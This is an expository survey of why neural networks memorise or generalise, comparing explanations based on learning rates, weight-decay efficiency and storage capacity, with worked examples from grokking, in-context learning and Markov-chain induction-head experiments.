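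I_K(∞) ∼ K^0.7.

Setting this equal to t_ICL gives the predicted threshold, up to a constant factor:

K* ∼ N^(1/0.7) e^(−β₀/0.7), or about N^1.43 e^(−1.43β₀).

The exponent of 0.7 has no derivation. It means ten times as many items take only five times as long to memorise, so each item needs half as many presentations. If the MLP stored every item independently, the time would grow in proportion to K.

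Other networks also need fewer presentations of each example when they have more examples to learn. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. With a fixed batch size, the networks reached 95% training accuracy after seeing each image about a + b/n times, where n is the number of images, a is 34.7 and b is about 75,000. This is about 59 presentations per image for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. The effect also appeared when random pixels replaced the photographs, so it does not require the images to have anything in common. Attri and Guth did not identify its cause.

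Multiplying their formula by n gives the total amount of training, an + b, which is a fixed start-up amount plus an amount proportional to n. Between 3,125 and 50,000 images, this total grows roughly as n^0.83, but for much larger n it would grow in proportion to n. If Nguyen and Reddy's MLPs behave the same way, K^0.7 describes the range they measured but would not hold for much larger K.

Another possibility is that networks get better at memorising with practice. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers to memorise random sequences of 100 bits. After 40,000 steps, they replaced all the sequences with new random ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. They attribute much of this speedup to attention heads that learn a reusable way of passing sequence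 information to the MLP, which stores the sequences. The K^0.7 law came from MLPs without attention heads, so this mechanism cannot be the whole explanation for that law.

The size of the effect also differs. For equally frequent items, a memorisation rate that grew as t^0.43 would produce an exponent of 0.7. In the transformers of Nguyen and colleagues, the rate grew roughly as t² to t⁶, which would produce an exponent between about 0.14 and 0.33. Some networks show no such effect. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports that the time at which diffusion transformers and GPT-style models begin to memorise grows almost in proportion to training set size, with exponents of about 1.0 to 1.1. The exponent in the threshold law should therefore vary with the network and the data. With proportional growth, K* would rise as N instead of N^1.43.

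### Tests in the full network

Nguyen and Reddy tested the predictions in the original one-layer transformer, where the attention output passes through the MLP. They first trained networks with many combinations of N and K and located the threshold K* for each N. K* grew as N^1.41, compared with the predicted N^1.43, so doubling the context length N multiplied the threshold by about 2.7.

The close match depends on rounding the exponent to 0.7. An exponent of 0.65 would have given a prediction of N^1.54, and 0.75 would have given N^1.33. Even so, the dependence on N is strong evidence against a capacity limit in this network. The number of items the MLP can hold does not depend on how many pairs are in the context, so a threshold set by capacity would not have moved as N changed.

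The threshold predicts which solution appears first but does not guarantee that ICL lasts. In the same network, ICL later fades if the attention layer has stronger weight decay than the MLP. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that on a different task, linear regression from examples in the context, transformers above the threshold generalised for 100,000 steps but kept moving closer to the memorising solution.

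To measure how long ICL takes to develop without memorisation, Nguyen and Reddy generated new items at every training step. They trained about 100 networks for each context length N and recorded when ICL accuracy passed 95%. The median time grew linearly with N, as predicted, and the times had a long tail of late runs at every N. A two-layer transformer also showed linear growth.

However, the linear law depends on the task. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied sequences in which each item and its label occupy separate positions. Copying then requires an *induction head*, a circuit in which one attention layer connects each label with the item before it and a second layer finds the label whose item matches the target. They reduced the circuit to three trainable numbers and proved that, when these start at zero, the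 circuit takes time proportional to N² to form. Before training, the first layer passes on only about 1/N of the signal that the second layer needs, which adds another factor of N to the time. If memorisation time still grew as K^0.7, the threshold would grow as N^2.9. On sequences from Markov chains, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* found that the time grows as N/log N, slightly more slowly than N.

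The theory also predicts that runs near the threshold should split into two groups. At K = 9,666, Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks that differed only in their random seed. Some learned ICL early, and others had not learned it when training ended after about 450,000 steps. Few fell in between. This fits the example with the slowing clock, in which only a narrow range of starting values produces a late success. Two networks with the same design and the same number of training items can therefore end up with different solutions because of small differences in their starting weights.

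### When the labels are balanced

The most unusual prediction is about the mix of labels in the context. In the standard task, each label is random, so a sequence of 100 pairs may contain 54 labels of +1 and 46 of −1. The target is one of the 100 items, so its label is slightly more likely to be the majority label. The network can therefore lower its loss a little by following the majority. This requires a positive w, so w starts to grow even when β is zero, and a positive w then makes β grow.

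If every sequence contains exactly 50 labels of each kind, there is no majority to follow. The attention term in the loss becomes

−(c₁/N)w(e^β − 1),

which is close to −(c₁/N)wβ near zero. The starting point is now a saddle, as in the two-weight chain: neither number can grow while the other is zero.

The loss can fall from this saddle in two directions. If w and β both become positive, the network learns ICL. If both become negative, the target attends less to its own copy than to the other items, and the network treats the labels it reads as evidence for the opposite answer. This works a little better than guessing because 50 of the 99 other labels differ from the target's and only 49 match it. The signal is so weak that w would have to be very large and negative to produce a confident answer.

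Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 networks at each K on balanced sequences. Far fewer learned ICL than on the standard task, and the threshold moved to a much higher K. At K = 31,336, three times the threshold on the standard task, many runs never learned ICL and some settled at intermediate accuracies. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes something similar in transformers trained with two labels. Some formed "anti-induction" heads, which attend to the wrong label. These networks copy both labels from the context and then subtract the wrong one.

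Storage capacity cannot explain the failures on balanced sequences, because the items and their labels are as hard to memorise as before and only the early signal for copying has changed. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the threshold depends on how copying is learned, although it does not test the memorisation law.

### What the minimal model leaves open

Nguyen and Reddy stress that they proposed the minimal model because it reproduces the transformer's behaviour, and did not derive it from the transformer. They assume that copying and memorising add separate logits, and that β and w capture everything important about how copying is learned. Neither assumption follows from the design of the transformer, whose MLP receives the target and the attention output together. The model also leaves out a step that rescales the transformer's inputs.

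Given these assumptions, the growth equations and the formula for t_ICL can be derived with a few approximations. The fall of c₁ over time and the exponent of 0.7 come from experiments. The theory can therefore predict how the threshold moves with N, but not that it lies near 10,000 for N = 100, because that number depends on constants the model does not supply.

The calculation also assumes that the vectors for different items don't overlap, which is exactly true only if the vectors are infinitely long. Random vectors of 63 numbers overlap slightly, and with enough of them in the context, the overlaps would add up and interfere with the attention layer. Nguyen and Reddy expect the theory to fail when N is large enough, but they did not work out how large. It may also be inaccurate to describe larger networks as having separate circuits. In the two-layer transformer of Singh and colleagues,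 the solution that replaced ICL still needed the correct label in the context, so the two solutions were not independent.

Most of these tests compare predicted and observed patterns without directly changing the learning speed of one circuit. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* did change it in experiments on Markov chains, and the threshold moved in the direction expected if the circuits race. Nguyen and Reddy limit their conclusion to the network they studied and accept that capacity may set the threshold in others.

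## The view that the cost in weights decides which solution lasts

The race between copying and memorising explains which solution a network learns first, but not why the network would later replace a solution that already fits the training data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the replacement to weight decay. On this view, learning speed sets only the order in which the solutions appear, and the one that needs smaller weights lasts.

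### Efficiency and three ingredients

A network that labels every training example correctly can still lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its logits. This normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training settles where the two effects balance.

Varma and colleagues call a circuit more *efficient* if it produces logits of a given size with a smaller *parameter norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose a memorising circuit needs a norm of 20 to produce a certain logit and a generalising circuit needs a norm of 10. The weight penalty is proportional to the squared norm, so the memorising circuit's penalty is four times as large. Strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one can therefore lower the network's total loss without changing its answers on the training data. This shift also raises its accuracy on new data.

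On this view, grokking occurs only if the task allows both a memorising and a generalising circuit, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. Nanda and colleagues had already identified a generalising circuit in networks trained on modular addition and shown that it keeps growing long after training accuracy reaches 100%.

### A simulation with two lookup tables

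To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a model with two fixed lookup tables, one generalising and one memorising, in place of circuits. On training inputs, both tables give the correct label a logit of 1 and the other 112 labels a logit of 0. The generalising table does the same on test inputs, but the memorising table gives the logit of 1 to a wrong label. The model multiplies the generalising table by a strength w_G and the memorising table by a strength w_M, then adds the results, so it answers test inputs correctly when w_G is larger than w_M.

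Each strength is the product of two trainable sub-weights. A product that starts with small factors grows slowly, as in the two-weight chain of Saxe and colleagues. The first sub-weight always starts at zero. The second starts at 1 for the memorising table and at 0.005 for the generalising table, which makes the initial gradient on the generalising table 200 times smaller.

A table with strength w has norm P × w^(1/κ), where P is its norm at strength 1. The formula is modelled on a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. The simulation uses κ = 1.2, and the memorising table has P = 2 in all three runs.

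| Run | P of the generalising table | Its starting sub-weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 | 0.005 | Test loss falls long after training loss |
| Generalising costs more | 4 | 0.005 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal speeds | 1 | 1 | Test loss falls together with training loss |

In the first run, the generalising table began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then largely replaced the memorising one, while the total norm fell. In the second run, the generalising table never grew. The third run had no delay and therefore no grokking.

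The end point can be calculated. Both tables give the same logits on the training data, so the cross-entropy depends only on the sum w_G + w_M, and the best split is the cheapest way to reach that sum. For κ below 2, this is where a small increase in either strength adds the same penalty:

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

With κ = 1.2, the exponent is 3. The generalising table ends up 8 times as strong as the memorising one in the first and third runs, and its best strength in the second run is an eighth of the memorising table's. Changing the learning speed does not affect this final ratio, but changing the cost in weights reverses it.

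The model also shows how a slow circuit can grow after a fast one has fitted the data. In the linear race between pathways, learning stopped once the winning pathway had removed all the error. Here, weight decay keeps the memorising table's answers from becoming fully certain, so some gradient always remains. A very weak generalising table incurs almost no weight-decay penalty, so this gradient keeps it growing.

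This depends on κ. If κ is 2 or more, the solution with the lowest penalty gives all the strength to the most efficient table. Above 2, however, the penalty rises so steeply near zero that a weak table may never start to grow. The memorising table could then remain in use because it grew first, even though its penalty is higher. Varma and colleagues meant the simulation as a check on the three ingredients, not as a quantitative model of real networks.

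### Why memorising costs more with more data

The simulation assumes that the generalising circuit needs less weight than the memorising one. To explain why it might, Varma and colleagues consider adding one example to a training set of D examples. If the network already labels the new example correctly, its weights can stay the same. Otherwise, it needs extra weight to fit the example. A generalising circuit labels every new example correctly, so the weight it needs, P_G, does not depend on D. A memorising circuit has to store almost every new example, so the weight it needs, P_M, rises with D.

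With few examples, memorising should require smaller weights than generalising. The *critical dataset size*, D_crit, is the value of D at which P_M(D) = P_G. Weight decay should lead to memorisation below D_crit and to generalisation above it. If the task has few possible inputs, even the full set of them may be smaller than D_crit.

The theory gives no formula for P_M(D). As an illustration, suppose each stored example adds the same amount c to the squared norm, so that P_M² = cD. Then D_crit = P_G²/c. With κ = 1.2, the ratio w_G/w_M becomes (D/D_crit)^1.5, which is 1 at the critical size, 2.8 at twice that size and 32 at ten times.

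Neither formula includes the strength of weight decay. Stronger weight decay shrinks both circuits but leaves their ratio unchanged. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that D_crit would not depend on this strength, although the time to reach the end point might. They also suggested that efficiency explains why an L2 penalty preserved in-context learning on Omniglot, since copying from the context is a general method.

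### Measured costs, ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. To measure how large the weights must be for memorising, they trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. To measure how large they must be for generalising, they trained networks on large datasets and kept the networks in which more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the known general method, which represents numbers as angles and adds them.

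For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the norm of the generalising networks did not depend on dataset size. The norm needed varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some generalising ones. Tests with random labels may also overstate the norm needed to memorise real sums, because a network can store one answer for both a + b and b + a only when the two labels match.

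The theory also predicted a new phenomenon, *ungrokking*. If a network has learned to generalise and then continues training on fewer than D_crit examples, it should go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs and then on random subsets. On small subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Final test accuracy changed sharply over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They found ungrokking on other modular-arithmetic and symmetry-group tasks too, and for most of these the transition again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

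Ungrokking is the best evidence that a solution's cost in weights matters separately from how fast it is learned. The network already has the generalising circuit, and that circuit still fits every remaining training example, so neither a head start for memorisation nor errors on the training data can explain why the network abandons it. Ungrokking also differs from ordinary forgetting, in which training on new examples overwrites what the network had learned, because these networks saw no new examples.

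Near D_crit, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. The network might then keep only one of them, or settle on a mixture and reach middling test accuracy long after fitting the training data. Varma and colleagues call the second outcome *semi-grokking*. They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, and at least 6 of the 200 networks clearly showed it, one of which ended at a test accuracy of 83%.

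Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking, because the theory allows either outcome and some of these networks may not have finished training. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy stayed near 55% for ten million passes through the data and then rose to 100% as the norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect the network had found a more efficient generalising circuit, and guess that many of the other partial cases would also have generalised fully with more training.

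The experiments also show that D_crit is not a single number. A network trained from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already generalised ended near 70% with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call D_crit "an oversimplified concept". In all the ungrokking runs, the final training loss was lower than that of a network trained from random weights, so the networks with random starts had not found the best available solution. What a network learned first still affected its final solution. The size of the weights a solution needs may determine which solution has the lowest loss, but training does not always reach that solution.

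### Slow movement among solutions that fit

Weight decay can also produce grokking without two separate circuits. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example with two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit it, but only w₁ = w₂ = 1 gives the right sum for every pair of numbers.

Training starts at (−1, 1). The error pushes both weights by the same amount, so the model quickly reaches about (0, 2), where the training loss is almost zero. The difference w₂ − w₁ is still 2, and only weight decay can reduce it. With a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²), the difference after time t is 2e^(−2λt), so it halves every 0.35/λ units of time. The weights drift along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 towards (1, 1), where the squared norm is 2 instead of 4. Weaker weight decay slows this drift, and without weight decay the model stays near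 (0, 2).

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that a large class of models trains in two phases when the strength of weight decay, λ, is very small. Training first follows almost the same path as it would without weight decay. After a time of about 1/λ, the weights begin to drift through the set of solutions that fit the data, in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. In one experiment with λ = 0.001, a model had to fill in a 20 × 20 table from half its entries. It fitted the known entries by about time 1. Its predictions for the missing entries began to improve around time 100, and by time 10,000 it had recovered the simple pattern behind the table.

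The proof supports the claim that weight decay determines the final solution, but it does not show that solutions with smaller norms generalise better. It also excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the classes perfectly, as in most experiments on modular arithmetic, because the weights then grow without limit unless something restrains them.

Whether a small norm helps depends on how one measures it. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression in which only some of the inputs matter, in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*. When training error was already close to zero, test error could still fall much further with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which pushes many weights to zero, than with one on the sum of squared weights. This late improvement was larger when fewer inputs mattered. In an extreme case, they constructed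 penalties under which training error stays at zero while test error jumps from zero to the error of a model that always predicts zero.

### Grokking without weight decay

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as Power and colleagues found on modular division. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay, and that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of the two effects. This would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker but sometimes still happens without it.

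Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They argue that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors in the softmax. As the logits keep growing after the network has fitted its training data, the wrong labels contribute so little to the softmax sum that the computer rounds them away. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 10^−7 to 1 leaves 1. The predicted probability of the correct label then becomes exactly 1, its gradient becomes zero, and learning stalls. They call this *softmax collapse*.

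To test this, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly with the logit when the logit is positive. With this change, a network trained on 40% of the sums modulo 113 grokked without weight decay, whereas before it had stayed at chance on the remaining sums. Its weight norm rose substantially as it generalised, so grokking does not require a falling norm.

Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay helps mainly by stopping the network from scaling up its logits. They built an optimiser that removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, and networks trained with it generalised without first memorising. Varma and colleagues had left open why the generalising circuit is slow to learn. These results suggest that it may be partly because the growing logits weaken the training signal.

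The replacement softmax changes the loss as well as the rounding, so either change could have caused the improvement. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, instead kept the standard loss and rewrote the calculation so that it no longer loses the small terms. They trained networks without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97. The standard and corrected versions behaved alike until test accuracy reached 61%, around step 1,250. The standard version then hit the rounding limit and its accuracy fell to 23%, while the corrected version's accuracy kept rising to 85%.

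With weight decay and a different optimiser setting, the corrected version reached 100% on the same task. Rounding therefore explains some failures without weight decay, but weight decay still seems to help after the correction. Rounding can also lower performance when weight decay is present. On addition modulo 31, the standard calculation averaged 94% and the corrected one 100%. Rounding is unlikely to have affected the main results of Varma and colleagues, who calculated the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, which has a much higher limit.

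Efficiency may still matter when the norm rises. It compares the size of the logits with the norm, and both can rise while the network moves towards a solution that produces larger logits for the same norm. Lyu and Li had proved earlier that gradient descent does this in networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when every weight is multiplied by c. After such a network has fitted its training data, its *margin*, the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the others on the hardest example, keeps growing relative to the norm. In this sense, training favours small norms even without a penalty on them.

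Without weight decay, this process is slow. In the simplest case, the margin m grows at a rate of e^(−m), so it increases only as the logarithm of time. Going from a margin of 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5. The network may also reach the rounding limit before it has moved far enough to generalise.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, explain why weight decay makes the switch sharp. They start training from weights multiplied by a large factor α. A tiny change in the direction of such large weights can fit the training data, so at first the network behaves like a model with fixed features. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the factor to about αe^(−λt), so the weights reach ordinary size at t = (ln α)/λ. Around that time, the network leaves its first solution and moves towards one with the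 largest margin for its norm. In experiments on addition modulo 97, larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the jump in test accuracy. Without weight decay, test accuracy still reached 100%, but it rose gradually.

Under the same theory, a network can also switch from a solution that generalises to one that does not. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task in which the early solution generalises and the one with the largest margin for its norm does not. The network reached perfect accuracy on both training and test data, but with further training its test accuracy suddenly dropped, which they call *misgrokking*.

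## The view that storage capacity decides, and a test against the view from rates

Learning speed and the weights each solution needs matter only if the network could use either solution. A network cannot memorise a training set so large that it contains more information than the weights can store. On the capacity view, this limit decides which solution a network uses, so it memorises its training set if the set fits into its weights and generalises if it doesn't.

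Suppose a network has P weights that can hold c bits each, so its *capacity* is cP bits. If memorising one item takes b bits, the network can memorise at most cP/b items. Above this threshold, memorising leaves errors however long training lasts. A general rule takes a fixed number of bits and works for every item, so it reaches a lower loss than memorising does. The threshold should rise in proportion to the network's size. If training runs long enough, it should not depend on how fast the network learns either solution.

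### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers trained on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Every sequence uses one task from a fixed pool of K, with fresh inputs and noise. It contains up to 16 random inputs x, each followed by its target, w·x plus noise. The transformer predicts each target from the examples before it.

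The transformer could behave like either of two ideal predictors. The memorising one stores all K training tasks, weights each by how well it fits the examples so far and averages them. No predictor does better on the training tasks. The generalising one is ridge regression, which fits the examples directly, without using the training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer transformer matched the memorising predictor. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

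To locate the threshold, Raventós and colleagues trained on more sequences per task while keeping K fixed. Below the threshold, the extra training brought the transformer closer to the memorising predictor. Above it, the transformer moved closer to ridge regression, although memorising would have given a lower training loss. The threshold lay between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and between 2^11 and 2^12 for a four-layer transformer of half the width.

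The difference between the two transformers fits the capacity view well. The larger one has eight times as many weights (about 1.6 million versus 0.2 million, by the usual count for this design of 12 × layers × width²), and its threshold is about eight times as high. Making the smaller transformer wider or deeper also raised its threshold. But widening the larger one did not change its threshold, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity limits only the smaller one.

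They also checked whether the networks above the threshold just needed more training. Below the threshold, the smaller transformer first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards memorising, after a time that grew roughly as K^0.47. If this trend had continued, quadrupling the training would have raised the threshold about 19-fold, but the threshold did not change. This suggests a limit on memorising rather than a delay, although the learning rate fell towards the end of every run, which could also have prevented late changes. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, however, found that transformers above the threshold on this kind of task were still drifting towards memorising.

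Raventós and colleagues found that their transformer did better on new tasks than a memorising predictor that blurs its stored tasks. The predictor spreads each stored task into a cloud, with the width chosen to give the best results on new tasks. The comparison matters because a network short of room might store every task imprecisely, and those imprecise memories might happen to work on new tasks. The result shows that blurred memory doesn't fully explain the transformer's success on new tasks, though a shortage of room may still make a network switch to a general method.

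Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. The capacity view could explain this if the penalty reduces how much the weights can hold, and the view from rates could explain it if the penalty slows memorisation. The result is harder to fit with the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues, in which the threshold should not depend on the strength of weight decay.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, found a similar transition in a simplified transformer that they could solve exactly. The model tends to memorise the training tasks when there are few of them relative to the length of each input vector, and learns a method that works on new tasks when there are many.

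### Counting the bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) provide the best current support for the capacity view. They first measured capacity on data that a network can only memorise. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits of information and each sequence carries 704. If a trained network assigns probability p to a sequence, a compression program can use the network to encode that sequence in −log₂ p bits. The saving, 704 + log₂ p bits, is how much the network has memorised about the sequence.

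Morris and colleagues trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million weights, for a million steps each, and added up the savings over each training set. As the training set grew, the total rose and then levelled off at a maximum roughly proportional to the number of weights. This maximum averaged 3.5 bits per weight in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.8 in 32-bit. A network with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete sequences.

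Morris and colleagues then trained networks on web text, which has general patterns to learn. The loss on unseen text began to fall only once the training set exceeded the network's capacity, at roughly 100,000 sequences. They suggest, as "one theory", that a network that can no longer store sequences individually has to share information between them. They call this change grokking, but they were comparing networks trained on sets of different sizes, whereas the grokking Power and colleagues described happens within a single network late in its training.

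These results are good evidence about where training settles, because a million steps of 2,048 sequences each amount to about 20,000 passes through 100,000 sequences, which is ample time for a network with enough capacity to memorise them. The results are weaker evidence about which solution the network used earlier. They also do not distinguish the capacity view from the rate view when the data exceed the network's capacity, because a network that cannot memorise its data also never finishes memorising them. The two views differ on networks that have enough capacity but need a long time to memorise the data.

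A measured capacity can depend on training time. When training ended, one network had stored about 18% and 45% less on the two largest random datasets than on smaller ones, and Morris and colleagues expected both totals to keep rising with more training. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures storage in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a finished model. For several models, the adapter's measured storage on the largest dataset was zero, because 16,000 steps had not brought a single training sequence below 704 bits. Other capacity estimates also differ, with *Physics of Language Models* (2024) giving about 2 bits of knowledge per weight after 1,000 exposures and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) giving about 0.8 bits per weight in its transformers.

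Even so, these figures allow a rough check on the regression experiments. At 3.5 bits per weight, the larger transformer of Raventós and colleagues could hold 5.5 million bits. A pool of 2^15 tasks contains 262,144 numbers, which leaves 21 bits for each, far more precision than noisy examples require. The network therefore has enough bits to store the tasks, so if capacity sets the threshold, the limit must be in how the network can use them.

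### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Changing how fast a network learns one solution, without changing how much it can store, tests the two views against each other. Gibson, Cui and Reddy did this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* and found evidence for two thresholds, one set by rates and one by capacity.

They trained transformers on Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between states, and the probabilities of its next state depend only on its current state. Each chain had 10 states, so a 10 × 10 table of probabilities described it. They drew K tables at random before training and kept them fixed. Each training sequence was a new random walk of up to 256 states through one of the K chains, and the transformer had to predict every next state. They tested generalisation on sequences from newly drawn chains.

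Four ideal predictors cover the main strategies. In their names, "Gen" stands for generalising, "Mem" stands for memorising, and the number indicates whether the predictor uses single states or pairs of neighbouring states.

| Predictor | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Counts how often each state has occurred in the sequence |
| 2-Gen | Counts which states have followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
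| 1-Mem | Identifies the chain from the frequencies of single states, then looks up its stored table |
| 2-Mem | Identifies the chain from the frequencies of pairs, then looks up its stored table |

For example, suppose the current state is A. Of the 200 states so far, 30 were B. A has occurred 20 times before, and B followed it 9 times. 1-Gen gives B a probability of (30 + 1)/(200 + 10), or 15%. 2-Gen gives it (9 + 1)/(20 + 10), or 33%. (The added 1 and 10 prevent probabilities of zero in short sequences.) Once 2-Mem has identified the chain, it gives the exact probability from the stored table instead.

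Recognising a known chain takes less evidence than estimating an unknown one. With 128 chains, 2-Mem gets close to its best loss after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs around 10,000 to match it. So 2-Mem has the lower training loss on sequences of 256 states, and it is the asymptotically preferred solution as long as the network can implement it.

All the transformers began with 1-Gen. When K was small, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. When K was large, they jumped to 2-Gen. At intermediate K, they jumped to 2-Gen and later drifted to 2-Mem. Gibson and colleagues saw the same strategies in many variants of the network and the data. However, a one-layer transformer never learned to use pairs.

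### The circuits

The main network has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and represents each position with 64 numbers. To find its circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the information passing along each connection, one at a time, with an average over many sequences. If the predictions changed a lot, the connection belonged to the circuit.

In 1-Gen, the first attention head averages over the whole sequence, and the first MLP turns this average into a prediction. 1-Mem uses the same average, but both MLPs combine it with the current state to look up stored probabilities.

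2-Gen uses an induction head. The first attention head fetches each position's previous state, and the second averages the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

2-Mem also begins by fetching the previous state. The first MLP then converts each pair of neighbouring states into a code. The second attention head averages these codes over the sequence into a *task vector* that identifies the chain. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. The first MLP has to be nonlinear, because averaging a linear function of the two states would leave only the frequencies of single states and lose the information about pairs.

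Gibson and colleagues tested the role of the task vector by running the network on a sequence from one chain while inserting the task vector from a second chain. The network then predicted the next state with the second chain's probabilities. The traced circuit is less complete for larger K. At K = 64 and K = 128, a network restricted to the 2-Mem circuit performed poorly, and restoring a few connections helped only a little, though swapping task vectors still had the same effect.

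### Why the generalising circuit appears suddenly

The switch from 1-Gen to 2-Gen is abrupt, even though its causes build gradually. Gibson and colleagues reduced the induction head to two main numbers: δ, how strongly the first head attends to the previous state, and β, how strongly the second head attends to matching positions. The full method needs both, so one might expect a saddle at zero.

Weak correlations make both numbers grow from the start. A random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it has just left, which favors attention to the previous state. Another weak correlation favors matching. Both numbers grow steadily while the loss barely changes. When they are large enough, attention concentrates on the right positions and the loss drops sharply. To test this, Gibson and colleagues removed the correlation that starts δ growing. As predicted, δ then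 grew as t² instead of t.

This theory does not predict how long the main network takes. Its N/log N law for the effect of sequence length N applies to plain gradient descent on sequences of fixed length. When a related network was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, to predict every next state, the time stayed roughly constant as N changed. The law also failed with rotary position encoding, which the main network uses to represent positions.

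### The lower threshold is a race

The lower threshold, K₁*, is the number of chains above which the network forms an induction head at some point in training. Gibson and colleagues measured how much of the second head's attention went to states that had followed earlier copies of the current state. If this share rose above 0.45 within 10,000 steps, they counted the head as formed. K₁* was about 94 chains.

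They trained 64 networks with K = 94 that differed only in their random seeds. Some formed the induction head early, others had not formed it after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. Nguyen and Reddy had found the same split near their threshold.

Lack of storage capacity cannot explain a threshold this low. The network has about 100,000 weights, and the tables of 94 chains contain 8,460 independent probabilities, since each row of ten must add up to one. At 3.5 bits per weight, the network could use about 41 bits for each probability, and even at 0.8 bits per weight it could use 9. Networks just above K₁* also memorise the chains later in training, which is more direct evidence that they have enough capacity.

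Gibson and colleagues then changed how quickly each circuit formed. In the first experiment, they multiplied the gradient on attention to the previous state by 0.1 and trained for ten times as many steps. This slows the formation of the induction head without changing the function the network computes from its weights. K₁* roughly doubled. In separate checks, 2-Gen formed later, while the rival circuit, 1-Mem, developed at its usual speed because it does not need to find the previous state.

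In the second experiment, the network received the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence. It learned a list of 64 numbers for each chain and added that list to the input of the second MLP. Because it no longer had to work out the chain's identity, it memorised faster. 2-Gen still formed at its usual speed, and K₁* rose about tenfold.

Slowing the induction head is the cleaner test because it leaves storage unchanged, so if capacity set the threshold, the threshold should not have moved. Supplying the chain's identity also adds 64 trainable numbers per chain, which could hold information about that chain's table. The tenfold shift may therefore come from extra storage as well as faster learning.

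### How an early lead can grow

To explain why the outcome is so sharp, Gibson and colleagues treat the network as a mixture of two circuits with a *gate* θ between 0 and 1:

p = θ p_gen + (1 − θ) p_mem.

Here p_gen and p_mem are the probabilities that the generalising and memorising circuits give to the correct next state. The loss is −ln p, so gradient descent changes the gate at a rate proportional to (p_gen − p_mem)/p, moving it towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. The gradient contains the factor θ/p for the generalising circuit's weights and (1 − θ)/p for the memorising circuit's weights. A circuit therefore also learns more slowly as its share of the mixture falls.

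Suppose the induction head has not formed and performs at chance, so p_gen = 0.1, while the memorising circuit has reached p_mem = 0.2. With the gate at 0.5, p is 0.15 and the factor for the generalising circuit is 3.3. If the gate falls to 0.05, p rises to 0.195 and the factor drops to 0.26, about a thirteenth of its earlier value. The generalising circuit then receives very little gradient, although the network's predictions are still poor and a working induction head would improve them. If the gate learns faster than the circuits, a small early lead can determine which circuit the network uses, regardless of which would be better in the end.

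This effect is stronger than the competition in Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, where memorisation slows copying only by reducing the error. With a gate, the weaker circuit's gradient shrinks even while the error remains large.

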